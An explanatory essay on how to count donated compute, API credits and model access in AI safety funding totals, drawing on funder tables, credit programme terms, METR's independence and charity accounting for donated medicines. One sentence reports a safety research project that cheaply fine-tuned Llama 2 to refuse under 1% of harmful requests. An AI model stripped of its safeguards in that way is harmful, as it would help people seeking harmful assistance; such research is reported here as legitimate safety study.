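# How to value donated compute and frontier model access when adding up AI safety resources

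## What AI safety resource totals count and what they leave out

AI safety is the study of how to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, together with the policy work and training that support it. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it, and several groups publish estimates of this spending. A resource total is an estimate of everything spent on a problem in a year, usually in dollars.

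Most published totals add up cash, but researchers who run experiments on AI systems also receive support in other forms. A cloud company may let them use its computers for free, and an AI company may give them prepaid credit for its models or let them study a model that it does not sell. Two estimates of spending on the same field in the same year can therefore differ because one counts the free computing and the other does not.

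In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years, or $50 million a year, to British academic research on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The support is computing capacity rather than grant payments, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) makes clear, but a reader of Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) could easily take it for cash. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a crowdfunding platform's digest of the field's donors, lists the pledge under "Not included". A total that counts the headline figure would therefore be $50 million a year higher than one that follows Manifund.

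### Models, tokens and credits

A modern AI model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on data. Training and using a model both take computing power, or compute. Companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests and get answers without having a copy of the model. Anyone can download and study the weights of an open-weight model.

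API customers pay per token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. At a list price (the published price before discounts) of $10 per million tokens, an experiment that uses 500 million tokens costs $5,000. Credits are a prepaid balance, stated in dollars, that the holder can spend only on one company's computing or models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, offers "cloud computing and API credits" in addition to cash grants. Researchers can use cloud credits to rent machines and run an open-weight model that they can inspect and alter, while API credits pay for answers from a model whose inner workings the company keeps to itself.

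### Why anyone wants a total

Suppose a donor has a million dollars and several problems to choose from. The donor wants to know where the money would do the most good. That depends in part on what others already spend, because people tend to fund the most promising projects first and later money has to make do with the rest. The good done by one more dollar is hard to estimate directly, however. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, therefore breaks it into three factors, which the critical essay *Against neglectedness* sets out as ratios:

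- Scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability: share of the problem solved ÷ proportional growth in resources
- Neglectedness: proportional growth in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, depends on the resource total. If a problem already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar raises its resources by the fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R.

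If R is $1.0 billion when only cash is counted, adding $100 million of free computing raises it to $1.1 billion. An extra $1 million then increases R by about 0.091% instead of 0.1%, so neglectedness falls by about 9%.

The extra million does not necessarily do 9% less good, because resources also appear in the second factor, solvability. If f(R) is the share of the problem that resources R would solve, then solvability is R × f′(R), the share solved per proportional increase in resources. Multiplying it by 1/R gives f′(R), the true return on one more dollar. Someone who includes computing in R, and bases solvability on how much would get solved if cash and computing grew together, will get the same return as someone who leaves computing out of both factors. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about effort that helps a problem only indirectly, which one may count or leave out as long as one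 does the same in both factors. The danger is combining solvability from a cash-only estimate with neglectedness from a total that includes computing.

The 9% does carry through under one common assumption, that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same amount. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern. If a donor holds solvability constant on this basis, resources affect the estimate only through 1/R, so what R includes matters a good deal.

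Even so, 9% is small compared with the differences the framework was built to detect. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so a 9% change moves the score by less than a tenth of a point. No plausible way of counting a $100 million gift would reverse a comparison between AI safety and global health, which receives about $300 billion a year. How free compute is counted matters more for finer questions, such as how fast the field is growing or which kinds of safety research are short of resources. Experiments on models use a lot of compute and policy research uses hardly any, so a gift that is small for the whole field may be large for one part of it.

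The framework offers little help with inputs other than money. Its neglectedness table has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and when these give different scores, the user should take the one that makes the problem look most crowded. A problem with $1 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff therefore scores 4, based on its spending, rather than the 6 its staff count alone would give. The table has no column for compute, so the user has to convert it into dollars or leave it out.

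*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee that a low total means a high return on additional resources. This seems right, because even the first dollar spent on a neglected problem may have achieved little. A total is only one piece of evidence about where money would help, and making it more accurate does not correct a poor estimate of solvability.

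### How the published totals are built

The most direct method is to ask what each funder gives. The November 1, 2026 version of Manifund's digest does this for thirteen funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
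| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot funds individuals, but thinks this does not change the overall picture much. Its figures support this. Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund by November 1. One year of that grant plus the $2.8 million is less than 1% of the 2026 column.

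A larger uncertainty is what the expected figures measure. Coefficient's $1 billion is an allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI safety. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that the organisation has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate, and the Foundation had published no list of the grants behind it. These uncertainties could distort the total more than leaving out a year of Nvidia's computing, which at face value equals a little under 3% of the column, though it would still rank seventh in the table, just above Lightcone Commons.

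80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* instead gives a cumulative figure of under $5 billion in philanthropy for AI safety up to mid-2026. The figure is based on Coefficient's giving, which had passed $6 billion by then. More than half of that went to other causes, leaving less than $3 billion for AI safety. Coefficient also made up well over half of AI safety funding through 2024, so the other donors together probably gave less than Coefficient did. The total is consistent with Trace, Manifund's database of individual grants, which had recorded $3.5 billion by November 2026. The formula needs a yearly amount for R, so this cumulative figure cannot be used there.

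Both counts cover philanthropy, which no longer provides most of the outside money if *A genealogy of AI safety* is right that government funding overtook it around 2023. The same analysis found about $268 million of venture investment in safety startups. It also found that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, draws about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Part of that gap may be work that companies do with their own staff and computers, which is not included in grant records.

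Another method is to add up what organisations spend. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt of this kind made for MATS, a research training programme. Over several weeks in spring 2026, a contractor looked for every organisation in the field and recorded or estimated its staff and annual budget. Double counting was a problem here too, because some people held posts at several organisations and one charity administered expenses for 26 research groups. Some organisations also worked on AI only part of the time. A programme for young researchers, for example, devoted perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, and the contractor had to decide how much of its budget to count.

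### Companies, and the computing they use

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers and seldom publish what their safety work costs. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) calculated these costs by multiplying the estimated number of safety researchers at each company by $300,000, a figure meant to include overheads and compute. It put the whole field's spending at about $6.6 million a year, up from $1.75 million in 2014. The Centre called the company estimates very rough and noted that if a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the spending counted for that researcher would rise about tenfold, whether or not the research improved.

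A related shortcut is to multiply the number of safety staff by an average salary, then double the result to cover everything else. Twenty researchers at $300,000 each would then cost $12 million a year. Doubling may have been a fair guess when most research spending went on people, but it probably understates computing costs at a frontier company today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the total expenses of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $9.7 billion for 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, leaving $2.9 billion for salaries and all other costs. Even if all $2.9 billion had gone on salaries, research computing would have cost 1.4 times the payroll, and the right multiplier would be at least 2.4 instead of 2. This is a company-wide average, though, and a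 safety team may use much less computing than the teams that train new models.

Other writers count people rather than money. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the industry's safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A headcount avoids having to price compute by leaving it out, so it cannot distinguish a team with thousands of processors from a team of the same size with none.

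Of these totals, the one from 2017 is the most explicit about compute. Funders' announcements since then have often combined cash and compute in one figure. The Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, began in July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as backed by over £15 million and offering up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, without stating whether the first sum included the second. The package was therefore worth either about £15 million, of which about £10 million was cash, or about £20 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million, which supports "people, time, compute and collaboration" according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, again with no separate amount for compute.

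Adding up only cash also treats identical research differently. Suppose two laboratories run the same experiments, each using $50,000 worth of the same model. The first pays with a foundation grant, so $50,000 enters the total. The second uses a grant of $50,000 in model credits (called "the example grant" from here on), which adds nothing to the total.

### The candidate rules

Leaving the example grant out is one possible rule, and there are four others.

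- Count it at list price, which adds $50,000.
- Count it at the donor's cost, meaning either the marginal cost (the extra expense of serving the requests on equipment the company already has) or the opportunity cost (what the company gives up by not using or selling the same capacity elsewhere).
- Count it at its cash-equivalent value, the smallest sum of money that the researcher would accept in its place.
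- Keep it out of the dollar total and report it on a line of its own, in tokens, hours of machine time or permissions to use particular models.

The last rule is attractive when a company lets researchers study a model that it does not sell, because such a model has no list price.

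## What companies and funders give besides cash

Only some gifts of computing come with a dollar value. A nonprofit may lend researchers time on its own machines, which it may measure in hours or not at all. A cloud company or an AI developer may give credits, which are stated in dollars but usually expire within a year. A foundation may give money that must be spent on compute, which a cash total already includes. Donors often publish the size and conditions of these gifts, but rarely how much the recipients use.

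### Time on a donor's own machines

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a computing cluster that safety researchers can use for free. In September 2025 it had 256 Nvidia A100s, a GPU model that is now old, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. CAIS also pays for a team that helps users. In one project on the cluster, researchers found that a few hundred dollars was enough to train Meta's Llama 2 model to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

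CAIS puts no dollar value on the compute it donates. Its 256 GPUs would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly, but no cluster is busy all the time. Each extra dollar in the assumed hourly price per GPU therefore adds at most about $2.2 million to the annual total. CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. These researchers receive both a grant and compute, but only the grant appears in a table like Manifund's.

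Public bodies also give computing time. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, lets applicants request 10,000 GPU-hours on one of two national computing services, Isambard-AI and Zenith. They must use the hours within three months of the award, which means running four to five GPUs day and night. A project that needs a month to prepare its data could easily lose part of the award. The scheme is not specific to safety, so only the hours that go to safety projects would count toward a safety total. The amount of work done in a GPU-hour also varies, since a newer chip does much more than an A100.

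Compute sometimes comes as part of a larger package. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, desks and private local compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, but Foresight gives no figure for the compute. It strongly favours applicants who will work at a hub in person, so researchers elsewhere might have to move or at least travel to benefit.

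### Cloud credits

Cloud credits are easier to value because the supplier sells access to the same machines to ordinary customers. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of credits per project for AI research and development. This was not a safety scheme either. Winners could spend the credits with one or more approved providers, which makes them somewhat more like cash than credits tied to a single company.

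The Alignment Project, the British fund described earlier, is the clearest public example in safety research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund decided each project's mix of cash, credits and expert help case by case. It normally paid the cash monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. The first round gave £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The Institute has closed applications and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

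It is hard to tell what the companies behind the fund contributed. Amazon's £5 million in cloud credits is an upper limit, so the amount used may be lower. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reports in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Anthropic also supplies computing, but it gives no value for Anthropic's share. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, which the AI Security Institute describes as funding without saying whether any of it came as credits.

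### Credits for models and for fine-tuning

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives API credits for work on the safety and social effects of AI. Anthropic has a similar External Researcher Access Program for safety and alignment research. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). It launched the scheme in August 2026 with *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

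The table also includes Anthropic's AI for Science programme because its published rules are a good guide to the terms that come with credits. It focuses mainly on biology and is not a safety programme.

| Programme | Usual maximum | Time to use it | What the credits buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | $1,000 | 12 months | OpenAI's public models |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, sometimes more | no figure | Anthropic's public models |
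| Anthropic AI for Science | $20,000 | 6 months | Anthropic's standard models |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | $50,000 | 12 months | Fine-tuning on Tinker |

The $1,000 for Anthropic's safety programme comes from *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The comparison found credit programmes for safety researchers only at Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had none, but they had published the weights of their best models, which researchers with suitable hardware could run without credits. A total that counts credits would therefore include OpenAI's contribution but leave out DeepSeek's.

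At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. That seems to be enough for a beginner's project, though larger experiments need far more. In *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes making 77 grants averaging about $650, most of which paid for compute and API credits.

The conditions on credits make them less useful than the same amount of cash. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* rules out extending credits, restoring them after they expire, or moving them when a researcher changes institution, so the researcher has to apply again. OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and delivers credits four to six weeks after each review, so someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months. A researcher with plenty of credit may also hit a rate limit, a cap on how fast an account can send requests,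 and has to ask OpenAI separately to raise it.

Both companies also apply their ordinary usage policies to people on free credits. This is especially awkward for safety researchers, many of whom study how to make a model misbehave. If an automatic check flags their prompts and the company suspends the account, they can't use the remaining credits until an appeal succeeds.

Under the August 2026 rules for AI for Science, Anthropic decides the amount of credits at its sole discretion, provides them "as is" and may cancel the programme. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising, and work out for themselves whether they owe tax. Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the value of the credits, whichever is less, so the recipient of a $20,000 award can usually recover no more than a twentieth of its value. The rules do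 let a research programme hold its credits in a single account and share them among its members.

Fine-tuning credits need a separate entry from credits for a finished model's answers because they support different experiments. Thinking Machines wants researchers to study questions such as whether a model's safeguards survive further training, and whether training a model on one narrow harmful task makes it misbehave more widely. To answer these questions, a researcher has to change the model and test it again, which credits for a finished model's answers do not allow.

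Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of Tinker credits "at current rates", which recipients may use only for the project they proposed. The company planned to support projects for up to six months, with regular check-ins, although the credits last twelve months. Universities may not take a share of the grant for overheads such as buildings and administration, as they often do with research grants. If a university insists, the researcher has to obtain a waiver, find other money or turn the grant down.

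In return, the company gains a permanent right to use the research, including to train its own products. Researchers also need its written approval to publish work that uses its materials or mentions the company. As written, this would let Thinking Machines block an unwelcome finding about its own models, although a separate agreement with the researcher or their institution can replace these terms.

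None of these programmes' published terms include the total awarded or how much recipients used before their credits expired. Multiplying the maximum award by the number of recipients gives an upper limit that is probably well above the actual total.

### Cash for compute

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in Manifund's table, gave Epoch AI $600,000. Epoch AI's *Funders* labels this grant "Compute budget" and lists it alongside Coefficient's general grants, including one of $22.7 million that October. Coefficient is a grantmaker, not a cloud company, so Epoch presumably received cash to spend with suppliers of its choice. A total of what funders give already includes this money, so adding Epoch's computing as a separate item would count it twice.

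Cash-only totals also include an unknown amount of compute that researchers bought with grants. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient's) *A Call for AI Safety Research* set aside roughly $40 million in 2025 for anything from quick grants for API credits to new research organisations. Some of that money paid for compute, but a funder-by-funder count treats the whole sum as cash.

The Anthropic Fellows programme falls between cash and credits. Fellows work on a safety project for four months with a mentor from the company, and each receives about $15,000 a month for compute, according to Anthropic. That comes to about $60,000 per fellow. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, so the total would be about $12 million if each had received the current amount for four months.

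The stipend for American fellows in the 2026 cohorts was $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. Each fellow's compute cost almost as much. The old shortcut of doubling salaries to cover everything else would pay for that compute but leave little for mentors or offices.

The programme is hard to classify because the $15,000 can cover both outside purchases and use of Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic does not publish the split. According to Anthropic's job advertisement, fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs. Anthropic has to pay an outside supplier when a fellow rents a machine from a cloud company, just as a foundation would, but only has to run its own model when a fellow uses Claude.

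OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, is even harder to value. OpenAI (2026) promises fellows a stipend, compute support and API credits but does not state the amount of any of them. Fellows do not get access to the company's internal systems.

### Free tokens and METR's independence

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens. METR calls the quantity "significant" but does not publish it. It uses the tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations.

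METR also judges these companies' products. In 2026 it published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, having tested both models before release. An evaluator that could lose its free tokens over a harsh verdict has a reason to be lenient, even if no company threatens it. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, lists free model access among its conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. She adds that several companies provide this access even when METR is not evaluating anything for them.

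Free tokens for METR's other research seem more troubling than free tokens for testing a company's own model. Tokens for testing are part of the cost of the test, and charging for them would make evaluators pay to inspect a product. Tokens for other research are closer to a gift, because they replace money METR would otherwise have to spend from donations.

As its main safeguard, METR has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it now also turns down donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. When Barnes wrote, METR was still open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also tries to reduce other conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain in its reports on companies.

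Companies still influence access under these rules. Before publishing its report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Paying for tokens would not have changed that arrangement.

Donations make METR somewhat less dependent on the companies. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so the organisation does not need the companies' money to pay its staff. It might also be able to buy the tokens comfortably, depending on how many it uses. It could not buy access to unreleased models, because the companies do not sell it.

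METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free tokens. Anyone who counts those tokens as donations in a resource total must also accept that AI companies partly fund METR.

### The example grant

The example grant's terms come from these programmes. An AI company gives a university laboratory the $50,000 in credits, for use on the models it sells to the public. At a list price of $10 per million tokens, the laboratory can buy 5 billion tokens.

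The grant's size and twelve-month limit match those of the most generous Tinker grant, but its credits pay for answers from finished models, not fine-tuning. The laboratory may use the credits only on the project it proposed. It cannot exchange them for money or pass them to another laboratory, and the university takes nothing for overheads. The company's usual policies and rate limits apply, and the grant includes no unreleased models. The laboratory is not evaluating the company, so METR's problem does not arise in this example.

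The company announces a gift of $50,000. It does not report how many of the tokens the laboratory has used when the credits expire.

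## Counting a gift at list price

At list price, the example grant adds $50,000 to the resource total, because an ordinary customer would have to pay $50,000 for the same credits. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. A resource total should show what the year's research would have cost to buy.
2. Donated and purchased computing should count alike, because they support the same experiments.
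3. List prices are public, so anyone can check what the donated computing would cost.

Counting donated compute at its purchase price fits the way donors use a total. If an AI company withdrew its credits and a foundation wanted the experiments to continue, the foundation would have to buy the compute, however little it had cost the company to supply. The purchase price is therefore a reasonable measure of the money the gift replaces, though the researcher might have preferred a smaller sum in cash.

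It also seems right to treat donated and purchased computing alike, which means counting a gift at what a buyer paid for the same computing. In the earlier example, two laboratories run the same experiments, one on a cash grant and one on credits. If the first negotiated a discount and paid $37,500, counting the credits at list price makes the second look better funded, although both did the same work.

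A public price is useful mainly for practical reasons. Anyone can look it up, whereas companies rarely reveal their costs and only the researcher knows what the credits are worth to the project. But most buyers may not pay the list price, and the argument for counting a gift at that price depends on a buyer really paying it. American charities have argued for years about the difference between list prices and what buyers pay, mostly over donated medicines.

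### Fair value in charity accounts

Charities that receive food, medicines or free legal advice must record a value for them in their accounts. In the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), require fair value. This is the price the charity could expect if it sold the gift in its principal market. KPMG's *FASB enhances presentation and disclosure requirements for NFP gifts-in-kind* (2020) explains that the principal market is the one with the most trade in that kind of item. If there is no principal market, the charity uses the market that would bring in the most money after transport and sale costs.

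Fair value can equal list price but is often lower, because it is based on what a seller would receive after discounts and rebates. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* reproduces FASB's worked example of an imaginary charity, which values donated cars at the prices it sold them for, food and clothing at estimated wholesale prices, and lawyers' time at current rates for similar work.

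Credits are harder to value this way because nobody can lawfully resell them. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* make credits non-transferable and state that they "have no equivalent value in fiat currency". That wording is better understood as a refusal to give refunds than as a fair value of zero, because the same terms cover credits that customers buy with dollars. FASB's example values an hour of a lawyer's advice at the going rate, even though the charity cannot resell that either. By analogy, an accountant would probably value credits at what similar customers pay for similar computing, after any usual discount.

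A donor's restrictions do not normally reduce a gift's fair value. KPMG reasons that fair value depends on the market rather than the particular recipient, and that a restriction on the recipient usually would not bind a later buyer. The condition that the laboratory use the example grant only on its proposed project would therefore not reduce the grant's fair value. The twelve-month limit could arguably reduce it, because the limit is part of the credit itself and any buyer would have to accept it.

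In September 2020 FASB issued a standard, ASU 2020-07, that made gifts in kind easier to see in the accounts. For financial years starting after June 15, 2021, nonprofits must list these gifts on a separate line from cash and break them down by type. For each type they must disclose:

- whether they used the gifts or sold them
- which programmes used them
- any policy on selling such gifts
- any restrictions from the donor
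- how they arrived at the value
- which market they took the price from, if the donor had barred them from using or selling the gift there.

The standard did not change the valuation method. According to KPMG, FASB worried that a change would have unintended consequences, since the same rules apply to many other transactions.

These disclosures would help someone add up donated computing, but they would not be enough to determine its value. The disclosure about use is qualitative, so a laboratory could correctly report that it had used its credits without mentioning that a fifth of them had expired.

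### Several prices for one model

AI companies charge different prices for the same model depending on how quickly the customer needs an answer and how much of the input the model has processed before. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the text sent to the model) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it produces). Batch processing, for customers who can wait, costs half as much, and fast mode costs twice as much. Customers can also cache input that the model will reuse, such as a long document that comes before each of a hundred questions. Storing this text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.20 per million.

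The table shows what a hypothetical experiment with a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens would cost at these rates. In the rows with caching, the researcher stores 10% of the input in the cache and reads the other 90% from it.

| How the researcher buys the tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fast mode | $24,000 |
| Standard | $12,000 |
| Batch | $6,000 |
| Standard with caching | $5,180 |
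| Batch with caching | $2,590 |

The most expensive method costs about nine times as much as the cheapest. OpenAI has a similar range. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same standard, batch and fast prices as Fable 5.2, and customers get 30% off if they can wait up to two hours for a request to finish, or 40% off if they can wait up to eight. Both companies charge 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region. The standard price can also depend on the length of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

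This matters most for gifts of tokens, such as the free usage that METR receives from AI companies. Even if METR published the number of tokens, someone adding them to a total would still have to choose a price. Standard rates, the natural choice, would overstate the cost of experiments that a careful buyer would run in batches. Many safety tests can wait for batch processing because they send a fixed set of prompts and score the answers later, but a test in which a model has to respond to events as they happen may not be able to.

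Credits stated in dollars mostly avoid this problem. A laboratory that can spend $50,000 of credits at batch rates gets twice as many tokens, just as it would with $50,000 in cash, and the face value of the credits is still $50,000.

Negotiated discounts do create a difference between credits and cash. Large customers may get a lower price for buying in volume or committing to a minimum spend. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, makes private offers to some customers through Amazon's marketplace, and mentions possible discounts for academic research, but it does not publish the rates. A laboratory with a 25% discount could pay $37,500 for usage that would consume $50,000 of credits at full price, unless the company gave holders of free credits the same discount.

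There is some evidence that scientists pay less than ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms* offer eligible researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes standard seats for free and premium seats for $15 a month. These are subscriptions, not API usage, so we cannot infer from them what discount a safety laboratory could get on tokens. But they make it doubtful that such a laboratory would pay the full public price.

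### Credits that expire unspent

A company can truthfully announce $50,000 of credits even if the laboratory uses only some of them. OpenAI's credits normally expire after a year, and Anthropic's *Credit Terms* let it set an expiry date for promotional credits. Projects often start late because a researcher has to hire someone, get approval from an ethics board or fix the code, but the time limit keeps running.

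Complaints on OpenAI's forum show that some people lose credits this way. In *Researcher Access Program API Grant Expired in 6 month?*, a researcher called powenlo1991 reports that a $5,000 research grant appeared to have expired after six months, halfway through the project, instead of the expected twelve. *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy* includes a complaint from a customer who lost over $1,000 and a reply from OpenAI's support team saying that it does not warn customers before credits expire. A few complaints cannot show how common this is, since people who spend their credits in time have no reason to post.

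If the purpose of counting gifts at list price is to show what the year's research would have cost to buy, the total should exclude expired credits, because they paid for no research. Unspent cash is different, because a laboratory that spends only $40,000 of a $50,000 cash grant still has $10,000 that it can return or, if the funder agrees, spend on something else.

Counting credits when researchers use them would solve this problem and also put the credits in the right year. A laboratory that receives a twelve-month grant in October will probably do most of the work the following year, but a total based on announcements puts the whole gift in the year of the award. Companies would have to publish how much recipients use, which they rarely do.

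### Falling prices

List prices also make it hard to compare gifts from different years. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, but $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. For the same number of tokens, the experiment in the table would cost $22,500 on Opus 4.1 and $6,000 on Opus 5.5. But newer Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, so the experiment would actually cost roughly $7,800 on Opus 5.5.

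Suppose Anthropic gave a laboratory enough free usage to run this experiment once a year, and the laboratory moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5. The gift's value at list price would fall by 65%, even though the laboratory could run the same experiment on a newer model. Someone looking only at the dollar figures would conclude that Anthropic had cut its support.

Prices can also rise. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1. The list-price value of a gift of the same number of Ultrafast tokens would double on March 1.

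Whether the total should fall when prices fall depends on what it is for. A donor who wants to know how much money it would take to replace this year's gifts needs this year's prices, so the figure should fall if computing has become cheaper. Finding out whether companies are giving more computing than before requires applying one year's prices to every year, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. That is possible only while comparable models remain on sale, and it requires a record of tokens as well as dollars. Gifts stated in dollars have the opposite problem, because $50,000 of credits looks the same each year even as it buys more.

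### The donated medicines

Drug companies often give medicines to American charities on condition that the charities distribute them only abroad, which protects the companies' sales at home. Many charities nevertheless valued the medicines at American prices, which are among the highest in the world. This made the charities look larger, and also more efficient, because it inflated their charitable spending but not their fundraising and administrative costs, which they paid in cash.

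In an invented example, a charity receives medicines that it values at $90 million and $10 million in cash. It gives away all the medicines, spends $4 million of the cash on fundraising and administration, and spends the other $6 million on programmes. It can report that 96% of its spending goes to programmes, although only 60% of the cash does. If it valued the medicines at $9 million instead, the 96% would drop to 79%.

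Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, described a more extreme real case in *Attorney General Xavier Becerra’s comments to FASB Topic 958* (2020). Two subsidiaries of a charity bought medicines from a European wholesaler for less than $225,000 and donated them to the charity, which reported them at over $34.9 million, about 155 times what they had cost. Becerra also objected to American list prices themselves. He wrote that charities had acknowledged that two common measures based on list prices were inflated and should come down by 40 to 80%.

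In 2018 the California attorney general's office ordered three charities to stop using misleading figures in their appeals. The three were Food for the Poor, MAP International and the Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB), which together reported almost $2 billion in revenue, according to The NonProfit Times. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Catholic Medical Mission Board, Inc. v. Rob Bonta* (2025) covers two of them. Food for the Poor had told donors that more than 95% of donations went directly to programmes, and CMMB had put its share at 97%. The attorney general calculated that about two-thirds of cash donations to Food for the Poor and 60.5% of those to CMMB had gone to direct aid. He imposed penalties of $1,088,000 on Food for the Poor and $409,575 on CMMB.

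The two charities appealed to an administrative law judge, who ruled that using American prices to value the gifts had not broken accounting principles. But the judge found their fundraising appeals deceptive, because cash donors would think that 95% or more of their own money went to programmes. The judge upheld the penalties and ordered both charities to stop giving California donors a percentage that combined cash with gifts in kind.

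A trial court then cancelled the penalties in 2021 because the laws behind them violated the constitutional right to free speech, but it agreed that the evidence supported the finding of deception. The attorney general did not challenge the free-speech ruling on appeal. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal set aside orders that barred him from enforcing the laws, because the charities had not properly asked for the orders or proved they needed them. It sent that question back to the trial court.

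In its statement, CMMB presented the 2021 ruling as a vindication. It cited the decision on free speech and the finding that it had valued its medicines properly, but left out the finding that its appeals were deceptive. A reader could easily conclude that the figures had been sound, when the judge had accepted only the accounting behind them.

FASB did not adopt Becerra's proposal either. He had argued that any buyer would consider the ban on American use, so the price should reflect it. The Nonprofit Alliance, which represents charities, had opposed a similar rule in a California bill in 2019. It argued that a charity would otherwise have to buy the medicines in the United States, and that prices in poorer countries could even be higher where volumes were low or one distributor controlled the market. FASB's worked example still uses American prices for medicines restricted to foreign use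 if they are legal to sell in the United States, but these are average prices close to what wholesalers pay, not list prices.

Some charities have since made it easier to tell cash from donated goods. Food for the Poor's *Financial Information* reports that donated goods made up 75% of its revenue in 2025. But it reports administration as 3.2% of total expenses, a total that includes donated goods. If goods were the same share of expenses as of revenue, administration would be about 13% of the remaining expenses. Direct Relief, a medical charity, plans its work on a cash budget that the value of donated products does not directly affect.

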